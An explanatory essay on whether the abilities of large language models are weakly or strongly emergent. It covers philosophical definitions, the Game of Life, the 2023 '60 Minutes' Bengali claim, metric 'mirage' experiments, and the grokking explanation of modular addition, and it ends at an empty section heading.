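# Weak and Strong Emergence in Large Language Models

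## What weak and strong emergence mean, and how the word reached AI news

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict the next word by training on huge amounts of text. Some of the abilities they gain this way, including arithmetic and translation, surprised the people who built them. Some philosophers, lawyers and policy analysts argue that these abilities are only "weakly" emergent, meaning that they are hard to foresee but are determined by the model's parts and can be explained from them. A property is "strongly" emergent if nobody could deduce it from the parts even in principle, and they argue that loose talk of emergence blurs the two. The argument bears on AI safety because a common worry about AI is that dangerous capabilities may appear before developers expect or detect them. Even if a capability can be explained in principle, people may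 not be able to predict it in time.

Emergence occurs when a whole system has properties that its parts lack on their own. O'Connor's (2020) Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Emergent Properties*, describes it as dependence combined with autonomy. A tornado depends at every moment on the air and dust in it, yet a person can understand tornadoes fairly well without knowing any particle physics. The idea goes back at least to Aristotle. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, argues that exactly two forms fit the cases people care about: a weak form that is compatible with physicalism, roughly the view that everything is ultimately physical, and a strong form that is not.

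### Two definitions of weak emergence

The philosopher David Chalmers warned that "emergence" covers at least two quite different concepts and that it is "vital to keep them separate" (Chalmers (2006), in *Strong and weak emergence*). His published definitions, which Ellis (2020) quotes in full in *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology*, both start from a high-level phenomenon that arises from a low-level domain. The phenomenon is weakly emergent if truths about it are "unexpected given the principles governing the low-level domain". It is strongly emergent if those truths are "not deducible even in principle" from truths in the low-level domain. Taken literally, the definition of weak emergence requires only that the truths be unexpected, and Chalmers (2002), in an earlier workshop paper, *Varieties of Emergence*, concedes that strongly emergent phenomena would probably count as weakly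 emergent too. People who call a phenomenon *merely* weakly emergent mean that it is unexpected but deducible.

Mark Bedau, another philosopher, had already defined weak emergence without mentioning surprise. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) considers a system whose parts change from moment to moment according to a fixed rule. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from that rule and the outside conditions (for a closed, deterministic system, just the starting arrangement), "but only by simulation", which means running the rule step by step. Other writers call such outcomes computationally irreducible.

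Both philosophers illustrate the idea with the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. The game consists of an endless grid of cells, each either "alive" or "dead", which all update at once. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. These rules and the first grid determine every later grid.

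The glider, a pattern of five living cells, returns to its original shape every four steps, but one cell further along the diagonal. Nobody reading the rule would expect travelling objects, so for Chalmers gliders are a clear case of weak emergence. The glider's journey is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because its position can be predicted without simulating every step. Once someone has worked through four steps by hand, they can calculate that after four million steps a glider on an empty grid will be a million cells further along the diagonal.

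Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, throws off debris and gliders in all directions. When Bedau wrote, the only known way to find out whether it grows for ever was to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau admits that he has no proof that a shortcut is impossible, and bases the claim on experience.

The two definitions differ over whether weak emergence depends on the observer. Chalmers thinks it partly does. In a 1990 note that he appended to the workshop paper, he wrote, "Emergence is a psychological property." Bedau maintains that it doesn't. Even an imaginary being that calculated at enormous speed would have to go through the R pentomino's 1,103 steps. If someone later found a shortcut, that would change only which properties we *think* are weakly emergent.

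The definitions also disagree about systems that are weakly emergent in Bedau's sense but whose broad behaviour is easy to predict for someone who has already watched similar systems run. This case matters more for AI. Bedau's later paper, *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, changes the rule slightly, so that both birth and survival need exactly two living neighbours. Almost any starting pattern then grows into a spreading, chaotic mass. After watching a few runs, anyone can forecast this growth and nobody is surprised by it, but the exact arrangement of cells at a given step can still be derived only by simulation.

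Bedau says that anyone with the rule and the starting conditions can, in principle, predict the system with complete certainty. In practice, they do so by watching the behaviour unfold, and he grants that some people would not call that prediction at all. Two short rules explain everything in the Game of Life, yet Conway proved that its patterns can work as a general-purpose computer. A classic result in the theory of computation is that the halting problem is undecidable, so no single procedure can tell for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down.

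### What would count as strong emergence

Nothing in the Game of Life is strongly emergent, but something would be if, whenever a certain large pattern formed, some cells inside it came alive when the rule required them to stay dead. Someone with perfect knowledge of the rule and the starting grid would then predict the future incorrectly, and would need an extra law about the pattern as a whole. Chalmers calls this downward causation. He finds the idea coherent but knows of no compelling evidence for it. If it exists anywhere, he would look for it in the interpretations of quantum mechanics in which measurement obeys a special law.

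Chalmers's one clear case of strong emergence is consciousness, the fact that there is something it is like to be a given system. He gives two well-known reasons: a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of brains could still not deduce what it is like to see red, and there seems to be no contradiction in a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness. If both points hold, the facts about experience cannot be deduced from complete physical knowledge. He still thinks that brain states fix conscious states in our world, but through additional basic laws linking the physical to the mental.

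Bedau instead defines strong emergence as the whole having new causal powers that nobody can explain from the powers of the parts. He finds the notion "uncomfortably like magic" and of no use to science. If conscious experience could not be deduced from physical facts and had no physical effects, a possibility Chalmers takes seriously, it would be strongly emergent by Chalmers's definition but not by Bedau's. Not everyone agrees that strong emergence is rare. Ellis, a mathematician, accepts Chalmers's definitions but argues that the properties of semiconductors are strongly emergent, because physicists can derive them only by using higher-level concepts. In the 1990 note, Chalmers had put neural networks on the same list as the Game of Life. He considered their "cognitive" behaviour emergent but deducible, "perhaps with great difficulty", from their simple units.

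### The machine-learning sense

In 2022 the word acquired a meaning that has little to do with weak or strong emergence. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper added that nobody would have predicted such an ability by extrapolating a scaling law, a fitted curve relating a model's average prediction error to its size, data or computing power. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is now the most used definition in the academic literature.

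The usual example is three-digit addition. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that a model with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Wei and colleagues give a clearer example of how such a pattern can mislead experts. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the cause was the network's design or its training objective. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later passed the test without the redesign they had suggested.

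The comparison here is between larger and smaller models, not between a model and its parts. Someone with all 175 billion parameters could run the larger network and derive every sum it gets right, and its addition would still be an emergent ability, because the smaller models could not add. Conversely, CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, points out that in the older sense *every* ability of a neural network is emergent, since developers specify only a simple structure and a training procedure. In that sense, a tiny model's grammar is as emergent as a huge model's arithmetic. Wei and colleagues also use "unpredictable" in a different sense, to mean unpredictable from smaller models. Their definition does not cover whether anyone could deduce the ability from the model's parts.

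The definition is also fairly loose. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed, and better training data can lower it. Researchers separately dispute whether the jumps are artefacts of measurement.

Krakauer and colleagues found that researchers also use "emergent" for sudden jumps, surprising results, and abilities that nobody explicitly trained into a model, such as reasoning by analogy. Even Wei and colleagues mix these senses, since they also call some tasks unpredictable because pre-training did not explicitly include them. Krakauer and colleagues prefer a stricter test called coarse-graining, which means replacing many microscopic details with a few higher-level variables that still predict the system's behaviour. Fluid dynamics does this for water without tracking molecules. Emergence in this sense doesn't have to be abrupt or surprising.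 By this standard, a jump in a test score is not evidence of emergence until someone shows what has reorganised inside the network.

### "Teaching themselves": the press in 2023

Most people did not meet the word in any of these technical senses. On 16 April 2023, a few weeks after an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, the CBS programme "60 Minutes" broadcast a report on Google. According to the transcript, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* (2023), correspondent Scott Pelley called emergent properties the most mysterious of the issues discussed. "Some AI systems are teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have," he said, and how this happens "is not well understood". His example was a Google program that had "adapted, on its own" to questions in Bengali, a language "it was not trained to know". James Manyika,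 a Google executive, said that after very little prompting it could "translate all of Bengali".

The claim about training was false. BuzzFeed News reported that the researcher Margaret Mitchell had pointed to Google's own paper on PaLM, the model in question, which lists Bengali as 0.026% of the training data. Google replied that it had never said otherwise. It said PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, and had then acquired the ability to translate and answer questions by itself, without being trained to do either. That claim is interesting, but it describes emergence in the "not explicitly trained for" sense, which is very different from a machine learning a language it had never encountered. The linguist Emily Bender also asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it. CBS did not reply to BuzzFeed News on the record. By then other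 outlets had repeated the story, including Quartz, which reported that the system had taught itself Bengali. NDTV reported that the clip circulated on social media again in February 2026, this time amid claims about sentient AI.

Magazine journalists covered emergence better than the broadcast did. A month earlier, Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023) had introduced emergence through flocks of starlings and living cells, then described language models that suddenly master a task at some threshold of size. The article doesn't mention that it has moved from the part-and-whole sense to the machine-learning sense, but it is careful with the facts. It reports that only about 5% of the tasks in one large test showed such breakthroughs, and that performance at guessing films from emojis improved more gradually once the researchers made the task multiple-choice.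 The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick suggested that larger models may have learned "something fundamentally new and different", or may be learning rules of thumb that smaller ones can't. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) covered in detail the views of sceptics of sudden jumps, along with those of their critics.

Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* is mostly about researchers looking inside AI systems and finding out how they work, though one line describes inventors as "baffled" by their own systems. In a companion podcast, *Should We Care About AI's Emergent Abilities?*, the editor George Musser distinguished between abilities that come from sheer size and abilities that go beyond the training task. He also said that one can always trace a model's response back to its training data, and that the result is "not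 magical".

None of these journalists used the term "strong emergence", and the idea is hard to find in what they wrote. To claim it, they would have had to say that complete knowledge of the network could never account for what it does. When Pavlick used the phrase "fundamentally new", she also said that choosing between the two explanations depends on a better understanding of how the models work, which makes the choice an open empirical question. Even on "60 Minutes", Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the models a "black box" but then said that the ability to understand them "gets better over time". Pelley and Manyika agreed on air that the systems are not sentient, and so ruled out the one property that Chalmers considers a clear case of strong emergence.

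The Bengali story comes closest to strong emergence, since a skill with no source in the training data would look like something from nothing. But even if the story had been true, the translations would still have come from the network's parameters, and anyone could have derived them by running the network. "60 Minutes" was wrong about what the training data contained. Some viewers may well have come away with a picture of AI that resembles strong emergence, though that is a guess. A fairer criticism is that the coverage presented a gap in current knowledge as a mystery and, in the worst case, made the mystery bigger by getting the facts wrong.

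## The philosophical case that language models are only weakly emergent

Few writers have argued explicitly that language models are weakly rather than strongly emergent. The fullest statement is Kim's *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?* (2024), a short essay published by the research network Max Planck Law. Kim worries that people use "emergence" to suggest that AI acquires a mind of its own. In Kim's account, a neural network consists of numbers and rules for combining them. Training adjusts the numbers to reduce error, and the trained network then turns new input into predictions. A single artificial neuron can't do this, just as a single brick can't provide shelter. But the numbers and rules fully determine the network's capacity to predict, so Kim classes that capacity as weakly emergent. Kim concludes that lawyers should stop looking for agency inside the machine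 and work out how to treat the many scattered human decisions behind it.

CSET notes in a footnote that some philosophers define emergence so that predicting the whole from the parts is impossible, but says those definitions "certainly do not apply to deep learning". The footnote includes no argument for this. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, adds that scientists who talk about emergence almost always mean the weak kind. Most machine-learning papers don't address the question, because they use "emergence" in Wei and colleagues' sense.

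### The argument step by step

None of these writers sets out the reasoning in full. A complete version would go roughly like this:

1. A trained language model consists of its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and its architecture, the fixed recipe for combining them with an input.
2. The weights and architecture, together with the input text and a random seed (the number that starts the program's random-number generator), fix the output.
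3. Every step from input to output is a piece of arithmetic that someone could carry out, given enough time.
4. So anyone who knew the weights, architecture, input and seed could derive the output, and could do the same for any other input.
5. An ability such as addition is a pattern in those outputs: the model gives the right answer to most sums.
6. The ability therefore follows from the parts in principle, and is not strongly emergent in Chalmers's sense.

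A model that reads at most 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, from a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 10^4,700 possible inputs. Because that number is finite, no theorem rules out checking them all in principle, but there are far too many for anyone ever to check in practice.

The same reasoning applies to training. The code, the data in the order the program reads them, and the seed that generates the random starting weights together fix the final weights. In practice, someone deriving the weights would also need to know how the computer rounded its arithmetic and in what order it did its sums. The rounding can depend on the hardware and on how it divides the work, and tiny differences can matter. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one starting weight by about a ten-billionth had as much effect as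 choosing all the starting weights afresh. A laboratory that reran its own training code could therefore end up with a different network. Needing these details makes the derivation much harder, but sensitivity of this kind is compatible with determinism. Havlík notes that chaotic systems such as the weather are sensitive in the same way.

Chatbots often give different answers to the same question because the network computes a probability for every possible next token and the program then draws one at random. Ordinary software uses a pseudorandom generator for this, and the seed settles every draw in advance, so the variation need not come from anything beyond the parts. Kim concedes that exact reproduction may be infeasible if the randomness comes from "natural entropy", meaning physical noise.

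Suppose, then, that a radioactive source supplied the draws. Nobody could predict the model's words from its weights, even in principle. But the weights would still fix the probabilities, and anyone with a record of the draws could derive the whole text. Bedau's definition allows for this. Berenstain explains in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that every accidental effect in a nondeterministic system counts as an external condition, just as the starting arrangement does. Strong emergence would require the network as a whole to do something further, such as skew the draws away from the probabilities it had computed. Always choosing the most likely token also removes the randomness, and a model that can add can still do so under that setting.

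### Why the argument leaves consciousness open

Treating an ability as a pattern in outputs is reasonable for addition, because anyone can check the answers. Consciousness is different, because someone could work through all of a model's arithmetic, derive every word it would write about its feelings, and still not know whether it experiences anything. Chalmers thinks the same is true of brains, because he believes the facts about experience depend on additional basic laws. Such laws, if they exist, might or might not apply to computer chips, and deriving a model's outputs wouldn't settle whether they do.

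Kim goes further and concludes that attributing human-like agency or personality to a network is as bizarre as personifying crystal growth. On Kim's reading, the weak account rejects the idea that new "top-down" powers, including agency and mental states, produce what a network does. But brains also consist of parts that follow rules, and human minds may be weakly emergent too. Wilson argues that some cases of consciousness plausibly are. If so, a system can be conscious even if its parts fix everything about it, so showing that a network is weakly emergent is no evidence that it lacks a mind. Kim may well be right about today's chatbots, but the conclusion needs a separate argument.

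Rizi rules out strong emergence altogether, arguing that anyone who invokes it for consciousness is no longer following the scientific method. That doesn't settle the question about machines either, and Rizi allows that thought or consciousness could in principle arise in silicon as well as in neurons. CSET's "certainly" therefore seems justified for capabilities, which are its subject, but too strong if extended to experience. This exception makes little difference to most worries about dangerous capabilities, because a program that breaks into a power station does the same damage whether or not it feels anything.

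### Downward causation in computers

Ellis, who counts the properties of semiconductors as strongly emergent, makes the same claim about computers. *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers* (Ellis and Drossel, 2019), written with the physicist Barbara Drossel, starts from the transistor, a switch that lets current through only when its gate voltage passes a threshold. The running program controls when that voltage rises and falls. The voltage appears in the equation for the electrons' energy as a time-varying term that the electrons don't supply. So the electrons' starting state alone doesn't determine where they will go.

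If an operator replaces a chess program with one that computes the airflow over a wing, different currents flow through the same hardware. Ellis and Drossel consider it sufficient for causation that the electrons would have moved differently had the program been different. They add that the same sorting procedure can run in Fortran, C or Python, on chips of different designs, which they regard as a sign that the higher level controls the lower one. They conclude that strong emergence "certainly takes place" in computers. *Recognising Top-Down Causation* (2012) similarly claims that computers demonstrate "the causal efficacy of non-physical entities", and *Quantum physics, digital computers, and life from a holistic perspective* (2024) denies that any physical level contains all the causes of what happens in it.

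Most of the description is right, but it doesn't establish strong emergence in Chalmers's sense. Ellis and Drossel grant that once a fixed program and its data are in memory, they uniquely determine what the computer does. They object that nobody could have predicted the program from the computer's state before it was loaded. They say the same of neural networks, whose weights depend on which examples the trainers use and in what order. But the argument for weak emergence already counts the examples and their order among the things one has to know. Someone who leaves them out has incomplete knowledge of the system, so their failure to predict the weights isn't evidence of strong emergence.

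An anonymous referee raised the related objection that physical states could do all the causing, since every input to a computer arrives in some physical form, such as the state of a memory chip. Ellis and Drossel agree that each abstract item has a physical counterpart, but insist that the logic drives the physics, because altering the algorithm alters the currents. But nobody can alter a stored algorithm without also altering the physical state of the memory, so this test can't show whether the logic or the physical state changes the currents.

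A sensible point about explanation remains. The sorting procedure explains why a list came out in alphabetical order better than the electrons do. But no transistor breaks its own rule during the sort, whereas a strongly emergent Game of Life would require a cell to break its rule.

### Determined by the parts, explained by the parts

The weakest step in Kim's essay is a small move from determination to explanation. Kim writes that a network's predictive capability is "reducible to—ie exhaustively determined by" its numbers and rules, and then that this fits "explanatory reductionism", the view that the parts exhaustively *explain* the whole. But the parts can determine a capability without explaining it. If a model adds three-digit numbers well and four-digit numbers badly, a printout of every multiplication inside the network would let someone confirm each answer, but not see why the model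 does worse on longer numbers. It wouldn't show them whether the model carries digits or relies on a patchwork of partly memorized cases, so they would have little idea which sums it would get wrong next.

Kim comes close to conceding this. The essay describes the "black box" problem as limited insight into how the numbers and operations translate into meaning, and that insight is exactly what people want when they ask for an explanation. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic, whom Havlík quotes, similarly said in 2023 that they understood exactly the arithmetic each neuron performs, but not why that arithmetic leads to the behaviour they saw.

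Temperature is an example of a property successfully explained from the parts. In a gas, it is proportional to the average of the particles' squared speeds, so a single formula replaces the details of some 10^23 particles. Rizi compares temperature with the ability of large language models to do arithmetic, since both appear only when there are enough parts. The comparison is fair as far as size goes, but a model's file of weights doesn't come with a similar formula showing how the weights produce arithmetic.

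Berenstain describes the gap more exactly by calling a state compressible if a shorter description can reproduce it completely. For example, if 28 cells of a 12 by 12 grid are black, a full description lists all 144 cells, but it is shorter to list the 28 black cells and say that the rest are white. If someone coloured the grid by tossing a coin for each cell, there would usually be no shorter description than the full list. Berenstain objects that Bedau's definition is too broad, because it includes many states in the Game of Life that can be derived only by simulation but show no organisation and don't seem to call for any explanation. Berenstain would count a state as weakly emergent only if it is also compressible.

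For a language model, the full record of a computation is like the list of 144 cells, and an explanation is like the shorter description. Because the weights determine the outputs, a full record is always possible, but a short description may not exist, or no one may find it.

Physics gives some reason to expect that researchers will explain a model's abilities only after observing them. Ellis and Drossel quote the physicist Anthony Leggett on Ohm's law, which relates the current in a wire to the voltage across it. According to Leggett, physicists can "derive" the law from microscopic theory only by adding assumptions that they would hardly have thought of without already knowing the answer. He also says that a true derivation of such laws is impossible in principle. That claim doesn't carry over to a trained network, where the rules for combining the weights are known and anyone can apply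 them. But the point about hindsight may carry over well, because researchers may need to see a model use an ability before they know what to look for in the weights to explain it.

### How far the dispute with Havlík is verbal

Havlík holds that the abilities of language models are genuinely emergent and that nobody can reduce them to the behaviour of individual neurons. He and Kim agree on most of the facts, although their positions sound opposed. Havlík accepts that a trained network with fixed weights is in theory deterministic. He bases his claim that the abilities are underivable on Bedau's "underivability without simulation", which Bedau himself calls weak emergence. Havlík prefers to speak of "realisation", because the way to find out what a network will learn is to train it.

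Havlík's claim of irreducibility is also milder than it sounds. He means that no analysis leads from the behaviour of each neuron to the abilities of the whole model, or from the abilities back to the neurons, and Kim never says that one does. No one disputes that studying a neuron alone reveals little, since a definition of strong emergence has to concern the parts together with their interactions.

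One passage is harder to reconcile with Kim. Havlík writes that there is no satisfactory way, even in principle, to deduce what a network has generalised from a detailed description of each neuron's activity. Taken literally, this would make the abilities strongly emergent in Chalmers's sense. It would also contradict his own determinism, because anyone with a full description of the network could run new inputs through it and see what it had generalised. Perhaps by "satisfactory" he means "without running the network". He would then be predicting that no compact explanation exists, a substantial claim that researchers can test by looking for one. He supports it mostly by appealing to the general complexity of such systems and to an analogy with thermodynamics, where philosophers still dispute whether the laws of heat follow from the mechanics of particles. That seems weak evidence about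 how any particular network adds numbers.

Havlík is more persuasive against the machine-learning definition. If researchers had only ever trained very large models, they would have no small models for comparison, so they could not call any ability emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense, even though the networks would be the same inside. Havlík concludes that a definition should refer to what happens within the network.

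Some of the remaining disagreement is about how strictly to define emergence. In *Emergence*, the physicist Ross McKenzie (2025) requires only novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its individual parts lack. He thinks nobody has established that unpredictability or irreducibility is necessary or sufficient for novelty. By his definition, addition is emergent in any network that can do it, whether the ability arrived suddenly or gradually, and Kim and Havlík could both accept that.

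### A stricter test: knowledge in and knowledge out

Krakauer and colleagues demand much more. They require coarse-graining, which means that a few variables inside the network must be enough to predict what it does. They argue that a sudden jump in performance doesn't show emergence, because a program that works only when it is complete will also improve abruptly when someone adds the last loop, and that improvement isn't emergent.

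They also distinguish two ways in which a system can come to have complex properties. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple parts following simple rules produce something complex. Quartz, for example, is piezoelectric, meaning it generates a voltage when squeezed. This comes from how its silicon and oxygen atoms interact, and nobody designed or trained them to produce it. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the system takes in structure from a complicated environment, as brains, economies and language models do. Training adjusts each weight individually, so an impressive output may reflect structure that was already in the training text. The more information language contains about the world, the weaker the case for emergence.

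The distinction explains why the same score can impress one reader but not another. When ice forms in pure water, the order must have come from the molecules, but when a model passes a law exam, a sceptic can reasonably ask how much law was in its training data.

Krakauer and colleagues sometimes take this too far, as when they say that we would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training "programs" it into a system. People who train a language model to predict text do not choose the methods it will use, and they may not have considered three-digit addition. Even if the data contain thousands of worked sums, they don't determine whether the network stores those sums or finds a general procedure.

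They don't rule out emergence in knowledge-in systems. Flocks of birds count as emergent, even though evolution shaped every bird. Each bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to the group, and an observer can describe the flock's movement without tracking individual birds. A claim of emergence in a language model would likewise need a mechanism for the parts and a simpler description of the whole.

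This requirement is separate from the question of whether an ability is weakly or strongly emergent. An ability might follow from the weights in every detail and still not meet the requirement, if the network had only stored a huge number of special cases. It would then be an overstatement to call the ability "merely weakly emergent". Test scores can't show whether a network has found a general method or stored enough cases, because both kinds of network may give the same answers.

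One candidate is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello. Nobody showed it a board, but researchers found what looked like a compressed representation of one inside it. Krakauer and colleagues consider this provocative but incomplete evidence. A later study described the supposed board as a large "bag of heuristics", and there was only weak evidence that the network relied on it to predict legal moves.

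## Experiments that try to explain the jumps

If a model's abilities follow from its parts, researchers should be able to show how. Some have checked whether the sudden jumps in test scores are real or come from how the tests are scored. Others have looked inside a network for the computation that produces its answers.

### Three-digit addition

The best-known jump is in GPT-3's three-digit addition scores, which were about 1%, 8% and 80% at six, 13 and 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, includes no model between the two largest sizes, so the "sudden" jump from 8% to 80% spans a thirteenfold increase in size.

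The test also gave no credit for an answer with even one wrong digit. If the model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^4.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all four right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 2 |
| 70% | 24% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 66% | 0.4 |
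| 99% | 96% | 0.04 |

Raising per-digit accuracy from 50% to 70% adds 18 points to the score, while raising it from 70% to 90% adds 42. Steady improvement on individual digits can therefore look like a long period of failure followed by a sudden jump.

One can also work backwards from whole-answer accuracy to per-digit accuracy. If every answer had four digits, GPT-3's scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to getting about 32%, 53% and 95% of digits right. Per-digit accuracy would then have risen faster, for each doubling in model size, before the jump from 8% to 80% than during it. This estimate is rough because digit errors aren't independent (one mistake in carrying can make two digits wrong).

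### The "mirage" experiments

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many reported jumps arise in this way. They added, as a second cause, that researchers often use too few test questions. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right will usually score zero on a test of a hundred sums.

They first gave models from the GPT-3 family two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. They kept the models' answers fixed and changed only the scoring. When they gave credit only for perfect answers, scores on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they counted how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on the all-or-nothing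 score.

They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence. In another researcher's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the cases. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article about the preprint, instead reports that 25 of 29 metrics showed no emergence. By either count, only a few metrics show jumps, although *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* calls the criterion for emergence debatable. That criterion required a model family's total improvement to be about 100 times the typical change from one model size to the next.

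In one experiment, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in vision models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. They trained networks of different sizes to compress small photographs and rebuild them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear abruptly as the networks grew. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving a network credit only if it classified every image in a set correctly.

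These results prove that a choice of metric can create a jump, but not that every reported jump arose that way. The paper says it does not rule out emergent abilities in language models. Schaeffer went further in the Stanford HAI article, saying there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The experiments can't support that claim, because they compared large models with small ones, not a model with its parts.

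### Jumps that remain

Wei and colleagues had considered the metric explanation in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the models' prediction error was already falling at sizes where test scores were still close to chance. But they called the explanation incomplete, partly because the falling error did not let them predict the size at which the scores would rise. Wei has also argued, according to Quanta Magazine, that for abilities like arithmetic only the right answer matters. That seems a fair reason for anyone who intends to use the answer to care about the jump, but it doesn't show that anything abrupt happened inside the model.

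Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provided stronger evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 language models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared the models by training loss, the average error in predicting the next token, instead of by size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well on 12 tests, whatever their size.

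On eight of the tests, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions with two continuous metrics, one of which was the probability that the model gave to the correct option.

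Once the loss drops below the threshold, performance climbs gradually rather than all at once. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this training text and tokenizer. One set of word problems is a translation of the other, so the four tests are not fully independent. Still, the result refutes the idea that continuous metrics always make emergence disappear.

Lu and colleagues, whom Havlík quotes, offered a different explanation in 2024. They concluded that the abilities are "not truly emergent" but result from in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. GPT-3 scored 80% on three-digit addition when its prompt included such examples, and did worse with fewer or none.

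This explanation traces many unexplained abilities to one, in-context learning, which can itself appear abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes a 2022 experiment by Olsson and colleagues on "induction heads". These components search the preceding text for an earlier occurrence of the current words and predict whatever came next. After A B C, for example, a second A B leads them to predict C. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, a continuous metric. It changed sharply over a short stretch of training, just as the induction heads formed, while the overall loss showed only a small bump.

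The researchers then altered the architecture so that these heads could form more easily. Single-layer models now learned from context, which they otherwise never do, and in deeper models the jump came earlier. This is good evidence that the heads caused the improvement, at least in the models studied.

If a model learned a thousand small skills, each suddenly but at different times, its overall error would still fall smoothly. A smooth average can therefore hide real jumps. All-or-nothing metrics can also create false jumps, and Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. They say it is an open question which of the remaining jumps reflect a real change of mechanism.

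Neither a smooth curve nor an abrupt one can show whether an ability is weakly or strongly emergent. An extra law about whole networks could take effect gradually as networks grew, producing a smooth curve. Water freezes abruptly, but nobody takes that as a sign of strong emergence. Running a network already shows that its outputs follow from its weights. A curve can't provide a shorter explanation of how they follow, so researchers have to look inside the network to find one.

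### A network that learned to add on a circle

The most complete explanation of a jump so far concerns modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a clock with 113 hours. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions and tested it on the rest.

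The network soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on questions it hadn't seen, so it had apparently memorized the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen questions jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the trained network adds:

1. It places each number on a circle. A number *a* becomes the angle 2πka/113, where *k* is a whole number called the frequency, and the network stores the sine and cosine of that angle.
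2. It combines the two numbers using formulas from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This gives the position of *a* + *b*. Going once round the circle is the same as subtracting 113, so the network needs no separate step for the remainder.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes the cosine of the angle between *a* + *b* and *c*. The cosine is largest when *c* is correct.
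4. It does this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results. At any single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. Different wrong answers do well at different frequencies, so only the right one scores highly at all five.

Nobody had programmed this method into the network. To check that the network used it, the researchers replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in one layer with simple trigonometric formulas, and accuracy did not change. Deleting the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while deleting all the others slightly improved it. A formula with five adjustable numbers, the kind of coarse-graining Krakauer and colleagues ask for, reproduced 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million output scores (one for every combination of two inputs and a possible answer).

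Nanda and colleagues also used this explanation to study what happened during the jump. They measured how well saved copies of the network from earlier in training performed using only the five frequencies. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized. From then until about pass 9,400, the circular method gradually took shape, although the test scores hardly moved. The scores rose sharply only in the last phase, when a training rule that penalizes large weights removed the memorized answers.

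The researchers could follow this progress only because they already knew the five frequencies from the finished network. They say they have no general way to predict when such a jump will happen.

Later work has both strengthened and complicated the account. Barez and colleagues report that a theory in which memorizing and general circuits compete predicted two new variants of grokking, which experiments then confirmed. Predicting new behavior is a much harder test than explaining behavior already seen. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites findings that different training settings lead to different circuits for the same task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) still treated as an open question why the frequencies emerge so reliably from random starting weights. In 2023, researchers published an explanation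 for a broader family of similar puzzles. A rival explanation followed in 2024, and a 2025 analysis found both incomplete.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

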